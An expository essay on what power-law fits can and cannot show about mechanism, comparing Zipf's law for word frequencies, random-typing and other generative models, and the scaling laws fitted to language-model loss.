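# What a power-law fit can show about mechanism, from random typing to AI scaling laws

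## Power laws, word frequencies and loss curves

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^(−a), in which multiplying x by a given factor always divides y by the same amount, however large x is. The exponent a sets how fast y falls. Researchers have fitted power laws to incomes, city populations, the number of species in a genus, the frequencies of words in books, and the errors of AI language models, which shrink as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. Many of these fits are very good, but a good fit may not show what process produced the curve. Researchers have argued about this for word frequencies for most of a century.

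In the power law y = 100·x^(−0.5), y is 100 at x = 1, 10 at x = 100, and 1 at x = 10,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the general form y = c·x^(−a) gives log y = log c − a·log x, which is a straight line with slope −a. The three points therefore line up on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. On the same axes, an exponential decline such as y = 100·2^(−x), which halves each time x increases by 1, bends downward more and more steeply.

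### Zipf's law

Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank, where the commonest word has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. It carries the name of George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard philologist, although Zipf (1945), in *The Repetition of Words, Time-Perspective, and Semantic Balance*, credited E. V. Condon with graphing the relation in 1928. Zipf's showpiece was James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which has 260,430 running words and 29,899 different ones. Tinteán's *Joyce and Mathematics* (2014) gives the counts at four ranks:

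| Word | Rank | Count | Rank × count | Log₁₀ of rank | Log₁₀ of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 2,653 | 26,530 | 1 | 3.42 |
| say | 100 | 265 | 26,500 | 2 | 2.42 |
| big | 1,000 | 26 | 26,000 | 3 | 1.41 |
| orangefiery | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 4 | 0.30 |

If the law held exactly, the product of rank and count would be constant, and each increase of 1 in the fifth column would match a drop of 1 in the sixth. The data come very close to this pattern. The last row falls short partly because the law would require a word to occur 2.65 times, and counts must be whole numbers.

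Other books fit a strict 1/rank law less closely. Zanette (2012), in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, lists the most common words of *David Copperfield*: "the" occurs 13,763 times, "I" 13,472 times and "and" 12,332 times. Under the strict law, "I" should appear about 6,900 times and "and" about 4,600. The tenth word, "my", should appear 1,376 times, but it appears 5,207 times. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot partly corrected such errors by adding a constant β to the rank r, so that frequency is proportional to 1/(r + β)^a. With a = 1 and the usual β of about 2.7, the prediction for "my" rises to roughly 4,000.

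The law works best in the middle ranks, and its slope also varies. Zanette fitted straight lines between ranks 50 and 1,000 for three books in three languages and got exponents from 0.67, for the *Aeneid*, to 1.20. Wyllys (1981), in *Empirical and Theoretical Bases of Zipf's Law*, found a narrower spread, 0.89 to 1.04, across eight collections of text, and remarked that Zipf had apparently drawn his lines by eye and assumed that the true slope was −1.

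Zipf's own explanation was the principle of least effort, which says that people act to minimise the work they expect to do over time. A speaker would save the most effort with a single word that meant everything, but the hearer would then have to guess which meaning was intended, and would rather have a separate word for each. Zipf thought the compromise was a vocabulary with a few very common words and many rare ones.

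That argument explains why the distribution is lopsided but not why it follows 1/rank in particular, and Wyllys points out that Zipf never clearly derived the equation from the principle. Mandelbrot later obtained the law, as a first approximation, by minimising the cost of sending words as letters and spaces. Zanette also describes a 2003 model by Ferrer i Cancho and Solé that is closer to Zipf's argument. It has 150 words and 150 meanings, and a computer repeatedly switches links between them on and off, accepting a change only when it lowers λ times the hearer's effort plus (1 − λ) times the speaker's. Near λ = 0.41, the word frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, but at other values of λ the power law doesn't hold.

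So least effort can produce the curve, given the right λ. But a monkey hitting keys at random can also produce something like it, as the psychologist George Miller argued in 1957.

### Loss and the formula for it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A p of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and a p of one tenth gives 2.30. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts to lower the loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is about 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction,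 and about four more operations to work out the adjustment.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, so long as neither of the other two held the model back. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents these fits, adding that doubling model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

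A pure power law heads for zero, and loss cannot get there, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and expected their trends to level off. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula that has since become standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor, and should equal the entropy of natural text (the unpredictability that remains however good the model). A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^b is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The last two terms are the power laws, and their sum is the excess loss. The parameter exponent is a, and the data exponent is b.

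Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this to more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This split of compute between size and data was quite different from the one Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

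The Chinchilla exponents measure something different from Kaplan's, so their apparently much larger values are not directly comparable. An exponent of 0.34 means that doubling the parameters removes 21% of the parameter term, which is by then a small part of the total loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can easily make an exponent come out at less than half its proper value. Because of E, total loss should not form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Only the excess loss should, and plotting it requires a value for E, which nobody can measure directly for real text and which must be estimated in the same fit as the other constants.

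Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, and traced the discrepancy to an optimiser that had stopped too early in the original work. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the original and new fits give similar total losses (1.92 and 1.97) but different data terms (0.14 and 0.075). The data exponent that a theory has to explain is also rather different in the two fits.

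Hoffmann and colleagues based the formula on a general statistical argument for splitting the loss into three parts. For the second and third parts, they cited theory that suggests exponents of about one half, but the fitted values were well below that. Their argument therefore gives a reason for the formula's shape but doesn't explain the fitted exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues go further, objecting that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives.

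### Describing, predicting, identifying

A fit might summarise existing measurements, predict new ones, or identify a mechanism. Identifying a mechanism means describing the process that produces the curve in enough detail to say how altering the process would change the curve.

A formula that fits existing data well may not extrapolate well. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. It does worse when fitted only to the runs that used less compute and extrapolated to those that used more, and the errors grow as the gap in compute widens.

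Researchers can use a power law to make predictions without knowing the mechanism behind it. Kaplan and colleagues offered their equations as a predictive framework and wrote in the same paper that "we do not have a solid theoretical understanding" of any of them. They compared the equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are like. Because that law holds for nearly every gas, it is useful for prediction but can't be used to identify a particular gas.

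Identification depends on a comparison. Call the good fit F, the favoured mechanism M and a rival R. Bayes's theorem gives

P(M | F) / P(R | F) = [P(M) / P(R)] × [P(F | M) / P(F | R)]

The left side is the odds of M against R after seeing the fit. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, the only term that depends on the fit. A good fit therefore favours M over R only to the extent that M makes such a fit more probable than R does.

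Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks least effort and random typing are equally likely explanations of a text's word frequencies. The text shows a straight Zipf curve, which least effort would produce 95% of the time and random typing 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so the probability of least effort rises from 50% to 51%. The person then finds a second feature that, among texts with a good Zipf curve, least effort would produce 60% of the time and random typing 5% of the time. That ratio is 12, which raises the odds to 12.7 to 1 and the probability to 93%. Nearly all of the increase came from the second observation. A longer text with a straighter line would not have changed this if random typing also gives straighter lines in longer texts.

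The 95% probability of a Zipf curve under least effort should also be a good deal lower. In Ferrer i Cancho and Solé's model, the power law appears near one value of λ. Until someone gives an independent reason for that value, the curve is weaker evidence for least effort, because the model had to be tuned to produce it.

In *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, Piantadosi (2014) lists more than a dozen derivations of Zipf's law, from random concatenation of letters to optimised memory search. He also concludes that being able to derive the law from a mechanism is very weak evidence for that mechanism.

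Likelihood ratios also appear in the scaling literature, where they are easy to misread. Besiroglu and colleagues report that their constants beat Hoffmann's unrounded ones by 42 units of log-likelihood, a ratio of e^42. That is overwhelming evidence for their constants over Hoffmann's in the same formula, but it doesn't help choose between two mechanisms that both lead to the formula with the new constants.

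### A distribution and a response curve

Word frequencies and losses (minus the irreducible loss) both give straight lines on logarithmic axes, but the lines represent different kinds of fact. A Zipf curve is a probability distribution over ranked items. The frequencies must add up to 1, so if one word's frequency rises, the combined frequency of the others must fall. The analyst computes the ranks by sorting the frequencies, rather than choosing them, so the curve has to fall.

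Piantadosi shows that estimating a word's rank and frequency from the same text can be misleading. Even if every word in a language were equally probable, some would occur more often than others by chance in any finite sample, and sorting them by count would give a declining curve that seems to need explaining. His remedy is to split the text at random into two halves and take ranks from one and frequencies from the other, which removes the spurious slope. A word that occurs 100 times might have 62 occurrences counted toward its frequency and 38 toward its rank. The curve also omits word order. As Zipf stressed, all 265 occurrences of "say" in *Ulysses* could come one after another on a single page without changing the word's point on the chart.

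Each point on a loss curve comes from a separate run, in which researchers choose the model size N and the amount of training data D, train the model and measure the loss. No rule of arithmetic forces the next point to be lower. Researchers therefore ask how far the measured losses lie from the fitted curve, whether another curve fits better, and how well the curve predicts losses from runs not used to fit it. For word counts, they ask instead how probable the whole sample would be under a power law and under other distributions.

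The larger difference is that researchers can set the input variable only for the loss curve. They can choose any N the budget allows, but they can't set a word's rank to 50 and see what frequency results. They can also keep the model and change the data. Barkeshli and colleagues did this by training transformers on progressively simpler imitations of English, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and then on random walks across artificial networks. For the random walks, anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the entropy, and so the irreducible loss, instead of guessing it.

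## How random typing produces a Zipf-like curve

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, imagined a monkey typing at random. The monkey hits the space bar with a fixed probability, never twice in a row, and hits every letter equally often. A "word" is any run of letters between two spaces. Miller showed that these words follow something close to Zipf's law, even though the monkey has no vocabulary, no message to convey and no aim of saving effort. Random typing of this kind is a null model, a deliberately simple process that researchers use to see which patterns arise without the cause they are studying.

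### From word length to rank

Suppose the keyboard has K letters, and the probability of typing a space is s. There are K possible one-letter words, K² two-letter words and K^i words of i letters. Miller used the 26 letters of English, so each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26.

The probability of any particular word shrinks at the same time. Every word has a first letter, because the monkey never hits the space bar twice running. After that, a word of i letters needs i − 1 more letters and then a space, which has probability s(1 − s)^(i−1). The K^i words of that length share this probability equally, so each of them has probability

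p = s(1 − s)^(i−1) / K^i

Miller set s at 0.18, a figure he took from English. Each extra letter then multiplies p by 0.82/26, which is the same as dividing it by 31.7. Longer words are therefore always rarer, and sorting the words by probability also sorts them by length:

| Letters in the word | Possible words | Ranks | Probability of each word | Share of all words typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
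| 1 | 26 | 1–26 | 0.0069 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 676 | 27–702 | 0.00022 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703–18,278 | 0.0000069 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 456,976 | 18,279–475,254 | 0.00000022 | 9.9% |

What remains is to eliminate length. A word of i letters has a rank of roughly K^i, so i is roughly ln r / ln K. Substituting this into the formula for p gives

p ∝ r^(−a), where a = 1 − ln(1 − s)/ln K

With Miller's numbers, a = 1 − ln 0.82/ln 26 = 1.06. Miller also worked out the constants by giving every word the average rank for its length, and got p = 0.11 × (r + 0.54)^(−1.06). This formula has the same form as Mandelbrot's corrected version of Zipf's law, but with a much smaller constant added to the rank. Dropping the 0.54 and rounding the exponent to −1 gives p = 0.11/r, which is close to the 0.10/r or so that Zipf found in most of the languages he examined.

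The same algebra applies whenever the number of items grows exponentially from one level to the next while the size of each item falls exponentially. Ranking the items by size then gives a power law, whose exponent is the rate of fall divided by the rate of growth. For Miller's monkey that is ln 31.7/ln 26, or 1.06 again. Mandelbrot called this "compensation between two exponentials". *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (Perline and Perline, 2015) quotes the phrase in connection with a 1950s model of city sizes. In that model, each city has a fixed number of satellite towns, each with a fixed fraction of its population, and the satellites have satellites of their own. With invented numbers, a city of a million might have 4 satellites of 200,000 people, then 16 towns of 40,000. Each level has four times as many towns as the one before, each a fifth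 of the size, so the exponent is ln 5/ln 4, or 1.16.

Removing either exponential destroys the power law. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2020) point out in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* that a keyboard with a single letter can produce only one word of each length. A word's rank then equals its length, and probability falls exponentially with rank. Zanette removes the other exponential by making every word the same length. All possible words then have the same probability, and any differences in their counts come from chance fluctuations, which don't follow Zipf's law either.

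The exponent is close to 1 in Miller's case because, as words get longer, the number of possible words grows almost as fast as the probability of each one falls. Two-letter words together make up 14.8% of what the monkey types and three-letter words 12.1%, though the typical three-letter word is far rarer than the typical two-letter word. If every word length had the same share, the exponent would be exactly 1. But infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than the whole, so the shares must shrink as words get longer, and the exponent is always somewhat above 1.

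### The staircase

The monkey's word probabilities fall in steps, while Miller's formula falls smoothly. The formula gives 0.0035 at rank 26 and 0.0034 at rank 27. The true probabilities are 0.0069 and 0.00022, because rank 26 is the last one-letter word and rank 27 is the first two-letter word. From rank 27, the true curve is flat for 676 ranks, while the formula falls by a factor of about 31. On logarithmic axes, the true curve is a staircase with steps of nearly equal width and equal height, and Miller's line runs down through it. The line is about 16 times too high at rank 27 and about half the true value at rank 702.

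Mandelbrot knew about the steps but thought that no simple expression could describe them. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues found one. The length of the word at rank r is log_K[(1 − 1/K)r + 1], rounded up to a whole number, and putting that length into the formula for p gives the word's exact probability. With K = 26, the expression in square brackets is exactly 26 at rank 26, so the length is 1. At rank 27 it is 26.96, whose base-26 logarithm is just above 1, so the length rounds up to 2.

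Whether a staircase counts as a power law depends on the definition. Mathematicians in this literature require only that the probability at high ranks stays between two power laws with the same exponent and different constants. Perline (2015), in *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent*, proves this for Miller's monkey, with bounds on the rank that remain a factor of 27 apart however far down the list one goes. *A Paradoxical Property of the Monkey Book* (2011) therefore places Miller's power law in the continuum limit, where a smooth curve replaces the steps.

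Zipf's plots of real books have no such staircase, except at the very end, where many words tie at one or two occurrences. The steps in Miller's model come from the assumption that all letters are equally likely, which he made mainly to keep the algebra short. This mismatch alone therefore doesn't rule out random typing.

### Unequal letters and larger keyboards

When some letters are more likely to be typed than others, a long word made of common letters can be more probable than a short word made of rare ones. Length no longer determines rank, so Miller's derivation no longer applies. Word frequencies still follow a power law, and an example with a two-letter keyboard can show why.

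Jelenković (2007), in *Power Law in Natural Languages and Random Text*, gives "a" the probability q and "b" the probability q². If q = 1/2, "a" has probability 1/2, "b" 1/4 and the space 1/4 (this monkey may hit the space bar twice in a row). If each "a" scores 1 and each "b" scores 2, a word with a total score of k has probability (1/2)^k × 1/4, whatever its length, so "aaa" and "ab" are equally likely. One word has a score of 1 ("a"), two have a score of 2 ("aa" and "b"), and three have a score of 3 ("aaa", "ab" and "ba"). The next two counts are 5 and 8. These are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, because a word with a score of 5, for example, is either an "a" followed by a word with a score of 4 or a "b" followed by a word with a score of 3.

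Fibonacci numbers soon grow by a nearly constant factor of 1.618, so the number of words grows exponentially with the score, while the probability of each word halves with each added point. Score therefore plays the same role as length in Miller's version, and the exponent is ln 2/ln 1.618, or 1.44.

For keyboards in general, the question was open until fairly recently, and some researchers suggested that unequal letters would give a lognormal distribution, meaning one in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Conrad and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Power Laws for Monkeys Typing Randomly*, settled it in favour of the power law. They used complex analysis to prove the result for keyboards on which the logarithms of any two letters' probabilities have a rational ratio, and presented an argument by Montgomery that covers the rest. Perline later gave an elementary proof, which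 counts words by their first letter much as the Fibonacci example does. The exponent a is the solution of

q₁^(1/a) + q₂^(1/a) + … + q_K^(1/a) = 1

where the q's are the probabilities of the letters. Since these add up to less than 1, the space having taken its share, the power 1/a has to be less than 1 to raise the sum, and a has to be more than 1.

How far the exponent exceeds 1 depends on the keyboard. If the letters are equally likely and s is 0.18, the exponent is 1.29 with two letters, 1.06 with 26 and 1.03 with a thousand. It tends towards 1 because the logarithm of K grows without limit while ln(1 − s) stays fixed. Perline showed that the exponent also tends towards 1 when the letters are unequal, provided that their probabilities come from a random division of a line. For a 26-letter keyboard, he picked 25 random points between 0 and 1, used the lengths of the 26 pieces as the relative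 probabilities of the letters, and scaled them to add up to 0.82. Other researchers had already noticed that English letter frequencies look much like the average result of such a division. The theorem holds for points drawn from any distribution, uniform or not, whose density stays below some finite limit.

Perline and Perline call this universality, meaning that many processes that differ in detail share the same exponents. This makes random typing a stronger competing explanation, because random typing needs only a reasonably large keyboard, while Ferrer i Cancho and Solé's least-effort model needs careful tuning. Universality also means that an exponent near 1 gives very little information about the keyboard.

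Miller was willing to change the number of letters in his model. Mandelbrot had found exponents of around 1.2 in real text, higher than 26 letters would give. Miller replied that English is redundant, since many letter sequences never occur, and that this effectively reduces the number of letters. Three equally likely letters give an exponent of about 1.18, and he noted that three letters plus a space fit fairly well with Claude Shannon's estimate of the redundancy of printed English. He may be right, but if the model can match an exponent of 1 with 26 letters and an exponent of 1.2 with three, each match is weaker evidence for it.

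Random typing never gives an exponent below 1, whatever the keyboard. Zanette states the opposite because of a sign error, which turns an exponent of about 1.07 for European alphabets into 0.93. Some real texts, including the *Aeneid*, have exponents below 1. This is some evidence against random typing as an explanation, but it is not decisive, because Zanette fitted the slope only to the middle ranks and the theorem describes the curve at very high ranks.

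### A limit on word length

The lognormal suggestion had some basis. Perline and Perline recovered a lognormal shape by limiting word length, in a version they call Monkey Twitter. They allowed at most four letters per word and gave the 26 letters unequal probabilities. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its letters and the space, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. Sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve, which makes the probabilities of words of any one length roughly lognormal. Of the 475,255 possible words, including one empty word, 456,976 have exactly four letters, so the list as a whole looks roughly lognormal too.

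The limit removes longer words built from common letters. These words would otherwise fill in the lower ranks and straighten the curve, so without them it bends away from the power law.

Hardly anyone examining the monkey's output would notice the length limit, because the word counts would fit a power law well. In Perline and Perline's example, the power law holds for about the first 100,000 ranks, and those words account for 97.4% of the total probability, so a sample of ordinary size consists almost entirely of them. With Twitter's old limit of 140 characters, no feasible sample would be large enough to expose the lognormal part, so a researcher could not detect the limit from the counts alone.

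### What a finite text contains

Even without a length limit, a finite text shows only the top of the curve. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, rederives Miller's exponent and adds a formula for the critical length, at which a particular word should turn up about once in a text of N characters:

k* = ln(Ns²) / [ln K − ln(1 − s)]

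For a million characters typed on Miller's keyboard, k* is 3.0 and the text would have about 148,000 words. Each one-letter word would occur about 1,000 times, each two-letter word about 32 times, and each three-letter word about once. More than half of the words would have four letters or more, and nearly all of those would occur only once. So only the one- and two-letter words, the first two steps of the staircase, would occur often enough for their frequencies to be measured with any precision.

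Berman warns that Zipf-like token frequencies in a language model's output are not evidence that the model has learned grammar or understands anything, since random typing produces them too. A model trained on real text will produce them if it roughly copies the frequencies in its training data. Berman recommends comparing a model's output with random text as well as with human writing, and checking for features that random text can't have, such as grammatical sentences and consistent facts about the world.

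The caution is sound, but the derivation doesn't support Berman's further claim that tokens drawn even from purely random text would have a power-law tail. Berman reasons that tokens, like the monkey's words, are strings of characters cut out of a longer string. But random spaces divide the monkey's text without regard to which strings are common, whereas the usual tokenisers start from single characters and repeatedly merge pairs that occur often, up to a fixed vocabulary size, so frequency determines what becomes a token. The result might still be Zipf-like, but Berman doesn't test this. The derivation also doesn't cover a model's loss, so it doesn't show whether a learner trained on random typing would improve along a power law.

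### Mandelbrot's costs and Simon's repetitions

Random typing was the third well-known derivation of the curve within a few years. Mandelbrot had published his in 1953. He assumed that each word has a cost, such as its number of letters, and looked for the word frequencies that minimise the average cost per unit of information. In Jelenković's notation, the word at rank j has frequency f_j and cost C_j, and the quantity to minimise is C/H, where C = Σ f_j C_j is the average cost per word and H = −Σ f_j log₂ f_j is the average information per word.

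Setting the derivative to zero, with the frequencies adding up to 1, gives f_j = 2^(−H·C_j/C). The information a word carries, −log₂ f_j, is therefore proportional to its cost. If a word that costs one unit has a probability of 1/30, a word that costs two units should have a probability of 1/900. In an efficient language, the most common words also have the shortest strings. With K letters there are K^i strings of length i, so the cost of the word at rank j grows roughly as log_K j. Because frequency falls exponentially with cost and cost rises logarithmically with rank, frequency follows a power law in rank.

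Mandelbrot's derivation has the same two exponentials as Miller's. The number of strings grows with length for the same reason in both, but the probability of each string falls with length for different reasons. It falls in Miller's because the monkey's keystrokes are independent and their probabilities multiply, and in Mandelbrot's because any other assignment of probabilities would waste effort. Both derivations then eliminate length, and the resulting curve doesn't show which reason applied.

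The economist Herbert Simon proposed a model that works with whole words instead of letters. *On a class of skew distribution functions* (Simon, 1955) starts from the variety of places where such curves appear, including word counts and the number of papers that scientists publish. Simon thought that if these had anything in common, it could only be the structure of the underlying probability mechanism. His model, as Zanette describes it, generates a text one word at a time. With probability α, the next word is new. Otherwise, it is an earlier word, chosen with a probability proportional to how often it has already occurred.

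Zanette solves the model with equations for the number of words that occur exactly n times, but a rougher argument gives the same exponent. When the text is t words long, a word that has occurred n times gains (1 − α)n/t occurrences per step on average. If it first appeared when the text was t₀ words long, its count therefore grows as (t/t₀)^(1−α). About αt₀ words are older than it is and have had longer to accumulate, so its rank is about αt₀. Eliminating t₀ gives

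n ≈ (αt/r)^(1−α)

which is a power law with exponent 1 − α. In a text of 100,000 words with α = 0.1, a word at rank 100 should occur about 63 times and one at rank 10,000 about once.

This process also involves two exponentials, which appear when the text's length is measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the vocabulary grows exponentially, and a word's final count falls exponentially the later the word first appears. The exponent is again the ratio of the two rates, (1 − α)/1.

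The three accounts differ in how the curve should respond to a change in the process. In random typing, adding keys moves the exponent closer to 1. In Simon's model, the curve becomes flatter when the writer introduces new words more often, and the size of the alphabet has no effect. In Mandelbrot's account, changing the relative effort that words require should change their frequencies. Simon's basic model also gives exponents below 1, while random typing gives exponents above 1.

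That last difference is not a clean test, because a small change to Simon's model removes it. Real authors introduce new words less and less often as a book goes on. In the three books that Zanette examined, vocabulary grows approximately as t^v, where t is text length and v is below 1. Once the model includes this slowdown, its exponent becomes 1/v, which is above 1. The revised model also predicts that books whose vocabulary grows faster should have flatter Zipf curves. The three books follow this order, though the predicted values are still some way off.

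Miller thought Mandelbrot's equation fitted word counts better than Simon's. Mandelbrot and Simon argued about it in six papers between 1959 and 1961.

### Was Zipf wrong?

Miller ended his paper by saying that Zipf's rule follows from simple assumptions, without any appeal to least effort or least cost. Eight years later, in an introduction to a new edition of Zipf's first book, which Zanette quotes, he concluded more bluntly that "Zipf was wrong." He argued that nobody would credit the monkeys with seeking a balance between uniformity and diversity, so that explanation was equally inappropriate for human authors.

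The 1957 claim is correct, but the 1965 claim doesn't follow from it. The derivation proves that a process without least effort can produce the curve, so least effort isn't necessary for it. This is not evidence that least effort plays no role in language.

Miller's random-typing argument removed most of the support that Zipf thought the curve gave to his principle of least effort. The case for that principle then depends on any other reasons to think that speakers try to save effort.

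Random typing starts with a probability of practically zero as a literal account of how Dickens wrote *David Copperfield*, and no curve fit can make it credible. Writers choose whole words from a stock they already know, and they leave most possible strings of letters unused. Random typing does make a vaguer hypothesis plausible, that some process unrelated to economy sets word frequencies in a way that happens to involve two opposed exponentials. For that hypothesis to compete properly, someone would have to identify the process in human speech. Simon's repetition of earlier words is a better candidate than independent keystrokes, since people do repeat themselves.

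### The monkey's efficient code

Both Zipf's argument and Miller's reply treat "random" and "economical" as alternatives. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues object that Miller's monkey is both.

They treat words as a code in which each item to be expressed gets a string of letters. The only restriction is that no two items may share a string. The code is optimal if it minimizes the mean string length, weighted by how often each item comes up. With the letters "a" and "b" and six items, an optimal code gives "a" and "b" to the two most common items and "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" to the other four. An optimal code never gives a more common item a longer string than a rarer one, because swapping the two strings would reduce the mean length.

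Random typing with equally likely letters passes this test because no reassignment of strings to the same set of probabilities could lower the mean length. Every shorter string is more probable than every longer one, and the monkey leaves no short string unused. Miller credited Mandelbrot with showing that random spacing is the optimal solution, and joked that if people were as smart as the monkeys, they would use every possible sequence of letters too. He added that leaving some sequences unused protects against errors, since a misprint is then less likely to produce another valid word.

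Random typing therefore does have a connection to economy, despite claims otherwise, because the code it produces is optimal. But no pressure towards short words produced that optimality. The monkey's long words are rare because they are long. In the least-effort account of language, frequency instead determines length, because people shorten the words they use often.

The optimality result also requires equally likely letters, which produce the unrealistic staircase. If "e" has a probability of 0.1 and "z" a probability of 0.001, then "ee" is ten times as common as "z", and swapping the two strings would shorten the average word. Random typing with unequal letter probabilities produces smoother curves, more like those of real books, but it doesn't quite minimize average word length.

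Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues regard random typing as a poor fit to real word frequencies, and their case for least effort doesn't depend on it. But their result weakens the evidence from another of Zipf's observations, that common words tend to be short. Many researchers have read this law of abbreviation as a sign of efficient communication. In Miller's version of random typing, word length is an exact linear function of the logarithm of probability, so random typing also produces this pattern.

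## Comparing random text with real text

Zipf showed that the words in books roughly follow his formula, and Miller showed that randomly typed words do too. But two texts can both roughly follow the formula without closely resembling each other. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) directly compared the rank curves of real and random texts because, according to them, none of the best-known papers that dismissed Zipf's law as meaningless had done so.

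### Ten books and their random counterparts

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg used ten English works. The shortest was *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with 27,342 words, and the longest was *Ulysses*, about ten times that length. For each work, they generated many random texts with the same number of words, so that text length could not account for any difference. As in Miller's model, the random texts never had two spaces in a row.

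They tried three versions of the monkey. The first hits every key equally often, including the space bar. The second also hits all letters equally often, but its keyboard has as many characters as the book uses, and it hits the space bar at a rate taken from the book. In the third and most realistic version, each character has its own probability. They tested this version with the book's character frequencies and with two small keyboards from earlier work, which have two and four letters.

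None of the plotted curves for random text matched those for real text. When all letters were equally likely, the curve had obvious steps, and matching the number of characters to the book made them wider. *Alice* contains 28 different characters, so its random counterpart has 784 possible two-letter words, all equally probable, at ranks 29 to 812. Giving the letters unequal probabilities smoothed the steps but still left humps among the common words, long flat stretches among the rare ones, and a tail that ran well past the last rank in the real book.

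Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg gave every occurrence of a word that word's rank and computed three statistics: the largest rank (which equals the number of different words), the mean rank, and the standard deviation of the ranks. They then measured each book's distance from the average random text, in units of the standard deviation across the random texts. Ten books, nine settings of the model and three statistics make 270 comparisons. The smallest distance was 36.8, for *A Christmas Carol* against the four-letter keyboard. For any distribution, the chance of landing at least d standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/d², which here is 0.0007. For random texts that used the book's own character frequencies, the smallest distance was even larger, at 85.7.

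Such distances tend to grow with the length of the text, so a large one rules out chance but doesn't show that the mismatch is big. Here the mismatch is big. *Moby-Dick* contains 218,522 words in total and 17,190 different ones. A monkey that typed the same total on Miller's keyboard would produce about 134,000 different words.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg concede that they tried only a few parameter values and that others might fit. In their results, every book has more different words than the two-letter keyboard with unequal letters produces and fewer than the four-letter one, so some keyboard in between should match a given book's vocabulary size exactly. It might not also match the mean and standard deviation, let alone the whole curve, and it would need tuning to each book.

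### Evidence from outside the rank curve

Random typing produces its curve by mixing words of different lengths, so it also predicts how common each length should be. The share of words falls by the same factor with each added letter, following a geometric distribution. On Miller's keyboard, the most common word length is one letter, at 18% of the words in the text. English has only two one-letter words in regular use, "a" and "I", and the typical word in real languages is longer than one letter.

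Ferrer i Cancho and Solé (2002), in *Zipf's Law and Random Texts*, tested more directly whether the curve comes from mixing words of different lengths. They took only the five-letter words of *Moby-Dick*, 1,248 different ones by their count, and found that these still follow a Zipf-like curve. If all letters are equally likely, the monkey's five-letter words are all equally probable and have no such curve. Giving the monkey Melville's letter frequencies makes some five-letter words more common than others, but the result still isn't Zipfian. This is better evidence against random typing than a poor fit to the whole curve, because differences in length can't explain the curve among Melville's five-letter words.

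Ferrer i Cancho and Solé also plotted the lexical spectrum, the share of different words that occur exactly f times. If the rank curve has exponent a, the spectrum should fall as a power law with exponent 1 + 1/a, which is 2 when a is 1. *Moby-Dick* fits this well. A random text of four million words from Miller's keyboard has a rank curve with about the right slope, but its spectrum doesn't follow a power law. When all letters are equally likely, words of the same length occur about equally often. This creates steps in the rank curve, which a straight line can still approximate, but it leaves gaps in the spectrum. In the million-character example from the previous section, each one-letter word occurs about 1,000 times and each two-letter word about 32 times, so hardly any word occurs 200 times. When the random text used Melville's letter frequencies, the gaps filled in and the spectrum had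 a slope of about 2. The spectrum is therefore evidence against equally likely letters, but not against random typing in general.

Vocabulary also grows differently in random and real text. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. In *A Paradoxical Property of the Monkey Book*, Bernhardsson, Baek and Minnhagen show that a monkey with four equally likely letters obeys this law almost exactly, with an exponent of 0.86. But in *Moby-Dick*, new words become rare faster than a single power law allows, so the curve bends on logarithmic axes. Shuffling the novel's words does not remove the bend, so it comes from how often Melville used each word, not from their order.

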